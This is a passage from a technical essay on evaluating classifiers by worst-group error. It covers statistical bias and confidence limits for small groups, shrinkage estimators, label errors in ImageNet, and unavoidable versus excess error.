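Levelling down neither lowers nor raises worst-group error. In the screening example, it is 30% both before and after the first group is harmed. A classifier can even have a lower worst-group error while making far more mistakes overall. Suppose three groups of 1,000 people have errors of 30%, 10% and 10%, and a new classifier has errors of 29%, 28% and 28%. The new classifier has a lower worst-group error because it makes 10 fewer mistakes in the first group, but it makes 360 more in the other two.

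Some defenders accept this result because the maximin principle gives priority to the worst-off group, and the other two groups still have lower errors than the first. A weaker version breaks ties in worst-group error by comparing the second-worst groups, then the third-worst. This would rule out levelling down in the screening example, but not the trade of 10 mistakes for 360. Priority for the worst-off is also hard to justify when that group's excess error is zero, meaning no classifier could do better on it.

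Worst-group error also has a mathematical defence, which Yang and colleagues use to set up their study. Suppose nobody knows what share of people each group will make up where the classifier is used. Worst-group error is the highest average error that any mix of these groups could produce, because the average can't exceed the largest group error and equals it if everyone comes from the worst group. A developer who minimizes worst-group error is therefore protected against every change in the shares, provided that the error within each group stays the same.

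This defence is strong when developers know nothing about the shares, but they usually know something. If the uneven classifier's worst class could never make up more than 40% of cases, the classifier's average error could not exceed 0.4 × 62% + 0.6 × 2% = 26%. That is still worse than the even classifier's 14%, but much better than 62%. A developer who knows such a limit should use 26% instead of 62%.

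### Worst-group accuracy and precision

Worst-group error is calculated from error rates within each true class or group, so it doesn't measure how often a prediction of a given class is correct. Yang and colleagues tested whether methods that improve worst-group accuracy also improve other measures. They used 12 data sets, six of photographs, two of text and four from medicine, with tasks such as detecting illness in chest X-rays and predicting death from clinical notes. For each trained model they computed ten metrics, including average, balanced and worst-group accuracy, average and worst-class precision, and average and worst-class F1.

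On the data sets they plotted, as worst-group accuracy rose, balanced accuracy tended to rise too, but worst-class precision tended to fall. The conflict is clear in CelebA, the set of portraits labelled by hair colour. The table compares ordinary training with the worst-group method of Sagawa and colleagues.

| CelebA | Ordinary training | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group error | 37.4% | 11.0% |
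| Worst-class precision | 76.4% | 61.5% |
| Balanced error | 6.6% | 6.7% |
| Average error | 4.9% | 8.6% |

Together, these percentages determine approximate counts. Out of 10,000 test portraits, about 1,330 show blond people and 8,670 show people with other hair colours.

| Out of 10,000 portraits | Ordinary training | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|
| Blond people labelled blond | 1,211 | 1,275 |
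| Blond people missed | 119 | 55 |
| Others wrongly labelled blond | 371 | 805 |
| Precision on "blond" | 77% | 61% |

Worst-group training finds 64 more blond people but also wrongly labels 434 more non-blond people as blond. The extra false alarms don't raise worst-group error, because the total of 805 is only 9% of the 8,670 non-blond people, below the worst group's 11%. They affect precision much more, because only about 2,080 people are labeled blond. Lowering the threshold in the blood-test example had the same effect.

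The improvement doesn't show up in balanced error either. Ordinary training does worst on blond men, but they make up only about 6% of the blond people in the training set. If the test set is similar, cutting their error by 26 points lowers the error on the blond class by about 1.5 points and balanced error by less than one point. The additional mistakes on other people cancel out that reduction.

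Worst-group error and precision do not always conflict. On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer on balanced groups reduced worst-group error from 30.9% to 9.0% and raised worst-class precision from 60.7% to 77.5%. On MultiNLI, worst-group training cut worst-group error from 33.2% to 24.0%, while precision fell by only 1.3 points. Whether the two measures conflict probably depends on how the method lowers worst-group error. A classifier that stops relying on a misleading background can miss fewer members of a class and also assign fewer examples to that class wrongly. If a classifier only predicts "blond" more often, it misses fewer blond examples but mislabels more of the others as blond. A developer can't know in advance which will happen, so it is worth reporting precision for each class alongside worst-group error.

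### What benchmarks and NIST report

Research on shortcut features usually reports average accuracy and worst-group accuracy. *Compositional Risk Minimization* also reports accuracy averaged equally over groups, and covers six data sets with between 4 and 360 groups. With ordinary training, worst-group error was 37.7% on Waterbirds, which has four groups, and 64.7% on NICO++, which has 360. By the splitting argument, the higher figure doesn't show that NICO++ is the harder task. Its average error was only 15.0%, and with about 50 test images per group, sampling error alone would give the worst of 360 groups a high measured error.

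The same paper shows that averaging worst-group errors can also hide a failure. It removes one group at a time from the training data and retrains the classifier, to test whether it can handle a group that was absent from training. On MultiNLI, the mean worst-group error across these trials was 41.3% for the paper's new method and 45.0% for an existing method, supervised logit adjustment. These means are within four points of each other, but in the hardest trial the errors were 69.0% and 80.3%.

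For face recognition, NIST publishes the error rates of the best and worst groups, along with several measures that compare groups. Three of these divide the worst rate by the best rate, the arithmetic mean or the geometric mean. Another is the Gini coefficient, which is the mean difference between groups divided by the mean rate. According to Biometric Update, NIST's leading candidate for a single summary measure in 2022 was the worst rate divided by the geometric mean.

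The ratio of the worst group's error rate to the mean depends heavily on which mean is used. The arithmetic mean of K rates is at least the largest rate divided by K, so the worst rate is at most K times the mean. NIST's false-positive results cover 50 groups, which limits the ratio to 50. The geometric mean has no such limit, and in the 2022 results the false-positive ratio using that mean ranged from about 6 to more than 300.

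None of these ratios shows whether an algorithm has improved. Suppose nine groups have a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 and a tenth group has a rate of 100 in 100,000.

| | Original rates | One low rate falls to 0.01 | Every rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst rate per 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Worst / best | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Worst / ordinary mean | 9.2 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Worst / geometric mean | 63 | 100 | 63 |

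In the second column of figures, every ratio rises even though one group is better off and no group is worse off. In the last column, every group is worse off but no ratio changes. NIST avoids this problem by printing the worst and best rates beside the ratios in its tables.

NIST splits false positives by region of birth, age and sex, but missed matches only by region of birth. Splitting missed matches by age and sex too would either raise the worst rate and its ratio to the best rate, or leave them unchanged. The choice of groups could therefore partly explain why the differences between groups are large for false positives and small for missed matches.

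## Estimating worst-class error from a finite test set

Worst-class error is defined over a whole population, but a tester has only a sample. The obvious estimate, called the plug-in estimate, is the largest class error on the test set. It is too high on average, especially when there are many classes with few test examples each.

### Why the largest measured error is too high

Suppose ten groups each have a true error of 10% and 50 test examples. Each group is expected to have five mistakes, but some will have more by chance. A single group has eight or more mistakes about 12% of the time, and at least one of the ten does 73% of the time. The largest count averages 8.45, so the plug-in estimate of worst-group error averages 16.9%, although every group's true error is 10%.

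The table gives the average plug-in estimate when every group has a true error of 10%.

| Test examples per group | 10 groups | 100 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.9% | 21.9% |
| 500 | 12.1% | 13.5% |
| 5,000 | 10.7% | 11.1% |

The plug-in estimate of worst-class error, which is the largest measured error of any class, can't be too low on average. It is always at least as high as the measured error of the truly worst class, whose measured error equals its true error on average. The upward bias almost disappears when one class is much worse than the rest, because that class then has the largest measured error in nearly every sample.

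The measured gap between the worst and best groups has a larger bias, since chance also lowers the smallest measured error. In the first example, the best of the ten groups has an average measured error of 4.0%, so the measured gap averages about 13 points even though the true gap is zero.

Sampling error could also have raised the NICO++ result in the previous section, a worst-group error of 64.7% over 360 small groups. By the same arithmetic, if every group had a true error of 15%, the average on that data set, the plug-in estimate of worst-group error would still average about 31%. Sampling error could therefore account for a good part of the gap between 15% and 64.7%, but not all of it.

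### Correcting measures of the spread between groups

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied six summaries of how much performance differs between groups, including the gap, the ratio and the variance. For the variance, they work out the bias exactly. If Y₁ to Y_K are the measured figures for K groups, μ₁ to μ_K the true ones and σ₁ to σ_K the standard errors, then

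expected variance of the Ys = variance of the μs + (σ₁² + … + σ_K²) / K

Each group's measured accuracy is its true accuracy plus an independent sampling error, which adds variance. With 100 groups of 50 people and a true accuracy of 80% in every group, the added variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032. The measured accuracies would then have a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points, even though the true accuracies are identical.

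Some of the other summaries use absolute differences. Noise raises these on average too, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel. Lum and her co-authors tested all six summaries in simulations that divided 5,000 people equally among 5 to 150 groups, with 1,000 runs per setting. Every summary was too high on average, and the bias grew with the number of groups. A developer who compared 15 age groups with 40 language groups could therefore find more disparity by language than by age, even if the true spread were the same.

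The simplest correction is to subtract the average squared standard error from the measured variance. The result is right on average, but a tester also needs an interval, and a common way to get one is the bootstrap. The tester draws new samples from the test set with replacement, recomputes the estimate for each, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of these estimates.

Here the ordinary bootstrap fails. The measured figures already contain sampling noise, and resampling adds almost the same amount again. For a group with true accuracy μ and n examples, the variance of the resampled figure is

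2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²

In the example above, the noise is 0.0063 instead of 0.0032, so subtracting 0.0032 once removes only about half of it. Lum and colleagues propose a double correction that subtracts both parts of the noise from each resample. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true variance in simulations with 100 groups.

| Simulated groups | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
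|---|---|---|---|
| Equal performance, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal performance, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal performance, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal performance, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

They then applied the method to Adult, a data set of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, with a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. The oldest of the eight age groups made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. Without a correction, the intervals suggested that recall on high earners differed between age groups and between racial groups. With the double correction, both intervals included zero. This removes the evidence for a difference but doesn't show that recall is equal, because groups this small can't provide much evidence either way.

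The correction applies to the variance, not the largest error, and the variance is a poor guide to whether a single group is failing. If 99 groups have an error of 10% and one has an error of 90%, the standard deviation is about 8 points. It is also 8 points if half of the groups have an error of 2% and half have 18%. To assess the worst class, a tester needs limits on that class's error.

### Confidence limits for the worst class

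An upper confidence limit lies above the true error with a stated probability, here 95%. For one class, the exact limit is the error rate at which the classifier would have a 5% chance of making as few mistakes as it did, or fewer. If it makes no mistakes on 50 examples, the limit e satisfies (1 − e)^50 = 0.05, which gives e = 5.8%. For a class with no mistakes, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of examples.

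With several classes, the tester can compute this 95% upper limit for each class and report the largest. The reported limit is at least as high as the true worst-class error with at least 95% probability, with no correction for the number of classes. This is because, for a fixed classifier, the class with the highest true error does not depend on the test data. The limit for that class is therefore at least as high as its true error with at least 95% probability, and the largest limit can't be lower.

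*Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (Hung and Fithian, 2016) gives the equivalent result for significance tests and credits it to Berger (1982). To reject the claim that at least one class has an error of 20% or more, a tester can test every class at the ordinary 5% level and reject the claim only if every test rejects.

A lower limit on worst-class error needs a correction for the number of classes, K. The largest of the K per-class lower limits is too high if any one of them exceeds the worst-class error. If each limit has a 5% chance of failure, the overall chance with ten equally bad classes could reach 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. Computing each limit at a failure probability of 5%/K keeps the overall chance at or below 5%.

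In the example with ten groups of 50 and a true error of 10%, the uncorrected lower limit is above 10% whenever at least one group has ten or more mistakes, which happens 22% of the time. The corrected limit is above 10% only when at least one group has twelve or more, which happens 3% of the time. If the worst group has nine mistakes, its measured error is 18%, and the limits are as follows.

| Limit on worst-group error | Value |
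|---|---|
| Upper, no correction needed | 29.3% |
| Lower, uncorrected | 9.7% |
| Lower, corrected for ten groups | 6.6% |

A tester who wants separate upper limits for each class that all hold at once needs the same correction. For a class with no mistakes in 50 examples, correcting for ten classes raises the limit from 5.8% to 10.1%.

The class with the fewest examples can determine the simple upper limit. A class with five test examples and no mistakes has an upper limit of 45%, so the limit on worst-class error is at least 45% however well the classifier does on the other classes. All of these limits assume that the labels are correct and that the tester listed the groups in advance.

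### Which class is the worst?

The class with the highest measured error may not be the one with the highest true error. Any of the K classes could have ranked worst by chance, so the cautious approach is to test the worst-ranked class at a level of 5%/K. Hung and Fithian prove that this correction is unnecessary when every class has the same number of test examples. It is enough to compare the two classes with the highest measured error, using an ordinary two-tailed test at the 5% level, which for counts of mistakes is Fisher's exact test.

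For example, suppose each class has 100 test examples, and the classifier makes 40 mistakes on the worst class and 22 on the second worst. The p-value for the difference is about 0.01, so the tester can identify the worst class. If the classifier made 30 mistakes on the second-worst class instead, the p-value would be about 0.18, and the tester couldn't tell which of the two classes was worse.

The shortcut can fail badly when classes differ in size, as Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker (2025) show in *Gaussian Rank Verification*. In their example, four quantities are measured precisely and a fifth, whose true value is slightly higher, is measured very imprecisely. If the fifth measurement comes out low, the test compares two of the precise measurements and confirms the wrong winner with a p-value of two in a billion. At a nominal level of 5%, this procedure makes a false claim at least 34.4%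 of the time. A rare class in a randomly drawn test set can cause the same failure, because its error rate is estimated from few examples and is therefore imprecise.

The replacement test compares the leader with every other candidate, adjusts for the leader having been chosen using the same data, and uses the largest of the resulting p-values. In the example this is 0.42, so the result is not statistically significant. The method assumes normally distributed measurements with known variances, which is a rough approximation for a class with a dozen examples.

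A small test set can narrow down the worst class when the classes' error rates are far apart. *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (Choi and Seo, 2025) considers a network trained on photographs spread unevenly across ten classes. Its errors were 96%, 89%, 86%, 75% and 67% on five classes and at most 6% on the others. With 16 test examples per class, the true worst class is among the three with the highest measured error more than 99% of the time.

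Identifying the worst class is harder. With the same ten errors and ties broken at random, the true worst class has the highest measured error about 66% of the time with 16 examples per class and about 97% of the time with 100. If the two highest true errors were 22% and 20%, those two classes would rank in the right order only 71% of the time, even with 246 examples of each. Confusing them would matter less, because both need about the same attention.

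### How many examples to collect

For a class with an error of about e, the 95% margin with n examples is roughly 1.96 × √(e(1 − e)/n). Solving for n at an error of 20% gives the second column of the table. The third column gives the number of random draws from the population that would contain that many examples of the class on average, if the class makes up 0.5% of the population.

| Margin | Examples of the class | Random draws at a 0.5% share |
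|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 62 | 12,400 |
| ±5 points | 246 | 49,200 |
| ±2 points | 1,537 | 307,400 |
| ±1 point | 6,147 | 1,229,400 |

With 49,200 draws, a tester has only about an even chance of getting at least 246 examples. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 54,500 draws. Where possible, collecting 246 examples of each class separately takes far less work.

When a sample has equal numbers from each class, its overall error is the balanced error. To get the average error, the tester has to weight each class's error by that class's share of the population.

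Sampling by class also requires a way to find members of the class without using the classifier. A hospital could use biopsy results to find malignant tumours. If it sampled only the images the classifier had labelled malignant, it would leave out the malignant tumours the classifier had missed, which are the errors that class error counts.

Less obvious selection also biases the estimate. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, drew samples from 68,371 chatbot replies that users had rated for satisfaction. They made rejected replies about twice as likely to be drawn, then analysed the samples as if they were random. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. If the tester knows each example's chance of selection and none of these chances is zero,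 weighting each example by one divided by that chance removes the bias.

A tester who only wants to rule out a high error may need fewer examples. Fourteen examples with no mistakes put the upper limit just below 20%, because 0.8^14 is 4.4%. But a classifier with a true error of 10% gets all fourteen right only 23% of the time, so a test this small would usually fail to rule out a high error even when the classifier is acceptable.

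### Borrowing information from other groups

Sometimes no more examples are available. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients that included only six Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 groups formed by race, age and gender had fewer than 25 members.

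Several methods improve estimates for small groups by using results from the others. Most of them use shrinkage, which moves a group's measured error towards a value predicted from the other groups. A basic version is

estimate = γ × measured error + (1 − γ) × predicted error, with γ = s² / (s² + d²)

Here d is the standard error of the group's measured error, and s is the typical distance between a group's true error and its prediction. Suppose a group has a measured error of 30%, a predicted error of 14% and an s of 5 points. If d is 10 points, γ is 0.2 and the estimate is 17.2%. If the group is larger and d is only 2 points, γ is 0.86 and the estimate is 27.8%.

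#### Regression on group attributes

Herlihy and colleagues get the prediction from a regression on race, age, gender and medical details, such as the number of earlier hospital stays. The regression also has a separate term for each group, so it can reproduce the measured figures if the data support them. They shrink these terms with a penalty and choose its strength by cross-validation.

A test of the method treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population and repeatedly drew test sets of 5,000 from it. The method's estimates were much closer to the truth than separate estimates for each group, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Its 95% intervals contained the truth about as often as they should and were up to 20% narrower. Narrowing the intervals by 20% would otherwise take about 56% more examples. But the intervals for the rate of missed readmissions were still too wide to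 show whether the groups differed.

An earlier method, *Model-based metrics* (2021), models the classifier's scores instead of its errors. It fits one model to the scores for the whole population, given each person's true class, group and other details, and calculates each group's error from that model. In the diabetes test, Herlihy and colleagues found that it was less accurate than their regression and that its intervals too often did not contain the true error. It also requires a classifier that produces scores, which rules out measures such as the word error rate of a speech recogniser.

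*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) predicts a group's error by adding up effects for its attributes, so the estimate for older women draws on data from both older men and younger women. It chooses the amount of shrinkage with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates how far the shrunken figures are from the true values without knowing those values. The method needs only each group's mean and size and an overall variance. It beat four alternatives on the diabetes data and on Adult, with the largest gains in small groups, and roughly matched an older shrinkage method on speech recognition.

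SureMap can also combine results from several customers of the same AI system, who may be willing to share group averages but not their data. In one test, an income classifier trained on Californian data was evaluated on data from 50 other US states and territories. With a tenth of the data, sharing averages roughly halved the typical estimation error and improved the estimates for 48 of the 50 places.

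#### Adding cheap predictions

The prediction can also come from data on individual examples. Kawano and colleagues estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's language model phi-4 on 34 types of question, using 932 of 9,324 questions, or about 27 per type. They already had earlier models' results on every question. One method, prediction-powered inference, averages the predicted results over all questions of a type and adds the mean difference between actual and predicted results on the sampled questions.

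The table gives the typical estimation error in percentage points. The first set of predictions is the share of earlier models that answered each question correctly, and the second consists of the results of a single model specialised in mathematics.

| Method | Share of earlier models | One mathematics model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate estimate for each type | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 7.4 | 10.6 |
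| The same, with a tuned weight on the predictions | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Tuned, with shrinkage across types | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| Tuned, with shrinkage that also uses the grouping of types into five benchmarks | 5.9 | 7.2 |

Poor predictions made the untuned method worse than using no predictions. With good predictions, the best method reduced the error from 8.2 to 5.9 points, about as much as doubling the number of sampled questions would. Shrinkage towards a common mean, without predictions, barely helped. Most of the benefit therefore came from the additional information in the predictions, which a tester with a new task may not have.

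#### When shrinkage hides the failing group

Shrinkage can hide a failing group. Suppose 100 groups have 50 test examples each, and the true error is 10% in 99 of them and 60% in the other. The true errors have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so simple shrinkage towards the overall mean gives each group's own test error a weight γ of about 0.58. The failing group's estimate is then about 39% on average, while its own 50 examples would give 60% on average.

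Khodak and colleagues warn that their estimates tend to understate disparity between groups, and advise testers to check confidence intervals too. They also found that their method lost its advantage when a few examples had extreme errors, and that one pooled average for all groups was more accurate when data were extremely scarce. The published gains of these methods are mostly averages over many groups, so they don't establish how well the methods estimate the largest group error. Shrunken estimates are useful for deciding where to collect more data, but a claim that no class is failing should rest on upper limits for each class's error, calculated from that class's own examples.

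### Synthetic test data

Another approach is to generate more test examples for small groups. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) trained a generative model on the real test set, used it to produce artificial members of a small group, and measured the classifier's error on them. They worked with tables of medical and financial records and checked each estimate against a large held-out set of real examples.

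The generator can improve estimates for a small group by applying patterns from the whole test set, much as shrinkage does. It learns only from the test set, so it adds no new information about the population. For groups defined by two attributes, the mean estimation error fell from 20.3 with real test data alone to 11.9 with synthetic data. Training five or ten generators and comparing their results gave intervals that were narrower than bootstrap intervals and contained the true value more often.

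van Breugel and colleagues say the method may fail when a group has only a handful of real examples, and also when it has many. With a handful, the generator has to guess what the group looks like from everyone else. If the classifier fails on the group because its members differ from other people in some unusual way, the artificial examples may lack that difference and make the classifier look better than it is. With many real examples, the tester can measure the error directly, and an imperfect generator only adds mistakes of its own.

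### Choosing a model and reporting the same score

Developers often train several versions of a classifier and keep the one with the lowest worst-group error on the test set. This can be a sensible way to choose, but the measured error then tends to understate the chosen version's true worst-group error, because the choice favours versions that did well on the test set by chance.

Suppose twenty versions of a model all have a true error of 40% on one class with 50 test examples, and low errors elsewhere. If their mistakes are independent, the lowest of the twenty measured errors on that class is about 27% on average. Taking the largest error over classes pushes the estimate up, but here picking the version with the lowest worst-class error pushes it down much more. In practice, different versions tend to fail on the same examples, which reduces this downward bias.

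The upper confidence limit also fails, because its proof assumes a classifier fixed before the test. In this example, the 95% upper limit for the chosen version is below the true error of 40% about 43% of the time. Dividing the allowed 5% failure rate by the number of versions corrects the limit but raises it. It is better to choose the version on one set of data and measure its worst-group error on another.

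In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied hospital models that predict deaths, long stays and readmissions. They chose models by their worst-group results on a validation set and reported the results on separate test data. One measure was the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. For deaths in hospital in their largest database, which had 212,140 patients, choosing by the worst group's AUC raised the overall AUC by about 0.007 but did not improve the worst group's AUC. Across all five prediction tasks, with few exceptions, ordinary training on the whole data set did at least as well for every group as any alternative.

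## When a high class error is not the model's fault

The confidence limits in the previous section assume that the test labels are correct, which they often aren't. Even with correct labels, a class can have a high error because nobody could classify its members reliably from the available inputs, or because it contains more than its share of difficult cases. A tester should consider these explanations before blaming the model.

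### Wrong labels

If 15% of the test labels in a class are wrong, a perfect classifier has a measured error of 15% on that class. More generally, suppose that a fraction q of the labels are wrong, that the classifier has error e on the correctly labelled examples, and that it gives the same wrong label on a fraction a of the others. Then

measured error = (1 − q) × e + q × (1 − a)

A perfect classifier has e = 0 and a = 0, so its measured error is q. A classifier that learned the same wrong labels in training could have e = 0 and a = 1, and its measured error would be zero. Wrong labels can therefore make the measured error too high or too low.

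Label errors especially inflate the measured error of rare classes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients are ill, and a clerk records the wrong diagnosis for 1% of the ill and 1% of the healthy. The records then list 198 people as ill, of whom 99 are healthy. Measured against these records, a perfect classifier has an error of 50% on patients listed as ill and about 0.01% on those listed as healthy.

ImageNet, the 1,000-class benchmark on which CLIP failed ten classes completely, has a similar problem. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) had 20 experts check the 13,450 wild-animal images in its validation set, which researchers normally use for testing. They found that 12.3% of the labels were wrong, with rates from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles. In 16 of the 269 classes, at least half of the labels were wrong. The worst class was the black-footed ferret, with 98% wrong, so a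 perfect classifier would have had a 98% error on that class. The species is endangered, and most of the images show domestic ferrets, which people photograph far more often.

*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) also found that only one of the 50 images in the black-footed ferret class showed a black-footed ferret. An expert confirmed 32% of the labels for polecats, 44% for weasels and 68% for minks. The unconfirmed labels were not necessarily wrong, since 30% of the mink images were too unclear to identify.

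Class names cause errors too. Every validation image in ImageNet's "canoe" class shows a kayak. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, classified 48% of them correctly under the original name and 100% when Kisel and colleagues renamed the class "kayak". It got every image of "sorrel" wrong under that name, which usually means a plant, but 98% right when the class was called "common sorrel horse". Names like these could explain some of CLIP's ten failed classes, though better wording did not help the five worst classes in the study by Shao and colleagues.

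### What corrected labels change

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, tested how far label problems explain the harm that augmentation appears to do to some classes. They trained the same network with different strengths of random cropping and, for each class, compared accuracy under the strongest cropping with the best accuracy at any strength. They then repeated the comparison with labels from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), which allow an image to have several correct answers.

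| | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Classes that lost more than 4 points | 83 | 37 |
| Mean loss on the 50 classes hit hardest under the original labels | 5 points | 1 point |

Measured with the original labels, accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 63% to 47%, but with the corrected labels it was highest under the strongest cropping. Some of the improvement is automatic, because the corrected labels accept more answers and so make the test easier. The 37 remaining classes still suggest that cropping does real harm. Among the confusions that cropping made worse, about 16% were between classes with practically the same meaning, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and 21% were between objects that often appear together. But 53% were between similar but distinct objects, such as a frying pan and a wok, and 10% were between unrelated ones, such as a bath towel and a pillow.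 The study measures losses caused by cropping, so it doesn't show how much of each class's total error comes from bad labels.

In August 2026, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues published a more complete correction, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, which relabelled all 50,000 validation images. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images contained objects from several classes, and 3.8% contained nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. On the images with at least one valid label, the new labels raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, from 72.5% to 77.6%. The accuracy of EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at about 91.3%.

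EVA-02 probably gained so little because it had learned some of the labelling mistakes. The published accuracies imply that it predicted the wrong original label for at least a third of the 4,150 images that have a valid label but were originally given a wrong one. With 1,000 classes, that is far too many to be chance. Its low measured error on a badly labelled class is therefore weak evidence that it recognises the class.

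Looking for failures also tends to turn up wrong labels. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) found 1,892 ImageNet images that 66 classifiers all got wrong. According to the new labels, 61% of these images had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Another 26% had a correct label but contained several labelled objects. Only 11% had a correct label and a single labelled object that none of the classifiers could name. Ranking classes by error probably turns up wrong labels too, so the classes with the highest error are the ones whose labels most need checking.

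Relabelling has errors of its own. The two full relabellings that Guo compared agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. Volkov and colleagues used seven trained annotators who were not wildlife experts. In an earlier study, their annotators accepted GPT-4o's answer about half of the time on difficult images where it had disagreed with them. So the corrected error rate for a class of similar-looking animals is uncertain by more than its sampling error.

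### Error that no classifier could avoid

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that some pairs of ImageNet classes were so similar that even that year's best models were right less than 40% of the time. In the extreme case of the class overlap described earlier, where two equally common classes contain indistinguishable images, every classifier gets half of those images wrong.

Excess error is the part of a group's error that a better classifier could avoid with the same inputs. The group with the highest excess error can differ from the group with the highest total error.

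| | Total error | Unavoidable error | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 28% | 2 points |
| Group B | 12% | 2% | 10 points |

Group A has the highest error, but a perfect training method would prevent only 20 mistakes per 1,000 people in that group, compared with 100 per 1,000 in group B. A developer who trains to reduce the worst-group error could spend all the effort on A and leave B as it is.

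Training for minimax regret avoids this by making the largest regret over all groups as small as possible. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) defines regret as a classifier's error on a group minus the lowest error that any classifier in a given set achieves on that group, the same gap used in multi-group learning. Regret equals excess error only if the set contains the best possible classifier for the group.

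In one of their examples, the task is to choose a single number, either 0.3 or 0.6, to predict outcomes in two groups. The outcome is always 0.1 in the first group, and it is 0 or 1 with equal probability in the second. The penalty is the squared difference between prediction and outcome.

| Prediction | Loss, first group | Loss, second group | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
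| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimizing the largest loss selects a prediction of 0.6 over 0.3, which reduces the second group's loss by 0.03 but raises the first group's by 0.21. Most of the second group's loss is unavoidable, because even the best prediction for a coin flip, 0.5, has a loss of 0.25. Minimax regret selects 0.3 because it counts only the loss above the lowest each group could have.

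Agarwal and Zhang also give an example where minimax regret makes the worse choice. Suppose, with errors in place of their abstract losses, that classifier A has errors of 50% on group 1 and 90% on group 2, B has 51% and 40%, and C has 0% and 100%. C is useless for group 2, but it sets the benchmark for group 1 at 0%. The largest regret is then 50 points for A and 51 for B, so minimax regret selects A over B, although A's error is 50 points higher on group 2 and only one point lower on group 1. Agarwal and Zhang say that minimizing the largest loss, which selects B, is arguably right here.

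#### Estimating the unavoidable part

We can measure total error on a test set, but we can't measure the lowest possible error because nobody can try every classifier. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) describes Agarwal and Zhang's method, which trains a separate model on each group and uses that model's training loss as the benchmark. With a large neural network, this benchmark is often about zero for every group, so subtracting it changes almost nothing.

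Measuring the separate model on new data avoids that problem, but the comparison can still mislead for small groups, because both models may have too few examples from the group. Suppose a group has an unavoidable error of 5% and the main model has an error of 20% on it. If a separate model trained on the group's 50 examples also has an error of 20%, the tester might conclude that the excess error is zero, when it is 15 points. Errors in the benchmark also bias each training step, as Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) show in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, though their method keeps the bias under control.

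Comparing the model with another therefore gives only a lower bound on its excess error. If the other model has an error of 12% on the group and the first has 20%, the first has an excess error of at least eight points, apart from sampling error. If no better model is found, the excess error could still be large.

In some tasks, repeated labelling gives upper and lower bounds on the lowest error any classifier could reach. Suppose there are two classes, and two annotators label each example independently, seeing only what the classifier sees. If they disagree on 10% of a group's examples, the lowest possible error against such labels is between 5% and 10%. Let p be the probability that an annotator gives an example the less likely label. The best classifier is wrong on that example with probability p, and the two annotators disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which lies between p and 2p.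 This method can't be used when the label is a future event such as a death, which happens only once.

#### Does unavoidable error still count?

People in group A could reply that the classifier is wrong about 30% of them, whatever the cause. A missed cancer is just as bad for the patient if every other classifier would have missed it too.

This reply is right about whether to use the classifier. An error of 30% may be too high for group A even if the excess error is only two points. Excess error is more useful for deciding what to do about the high error, because further training on the same inputs can remove at most those two points. The developer may still do better by changing the inputs, for example with a second blood test or a sharper image, or by leaving the decision to a doctor.

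### A different mix of cases

Two groups can also have different error rates even when the model does equally well on similar cases in both. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of large tumours and 40% of small ones in both groups. If 20% of the tumours in the first group are small, it misses 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12% of them overall. If 60% are small in the second group, it misses 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 40% = 26%.

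In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue that such differences are normal even for the best possible model. They consider several ways groups can differ, and ask whether the difference in error disappears when the tester compares people with the same inputs or the same correct class. The table gives their answers for the best model that doesn't use group membership as an input.

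| Type of difference | What differs between groups | What stays the same | Comparison that removes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each input is | Probability of each class for a given input | Same inputs |
| Label shift | Shares of the classes | Inputs within each class | Same correct class |
| Outcome shift | Probability of each class for a given input | How common each input is | Neither |
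| Presentation shift | Inputs within each class | Shares of the classes | Neither |

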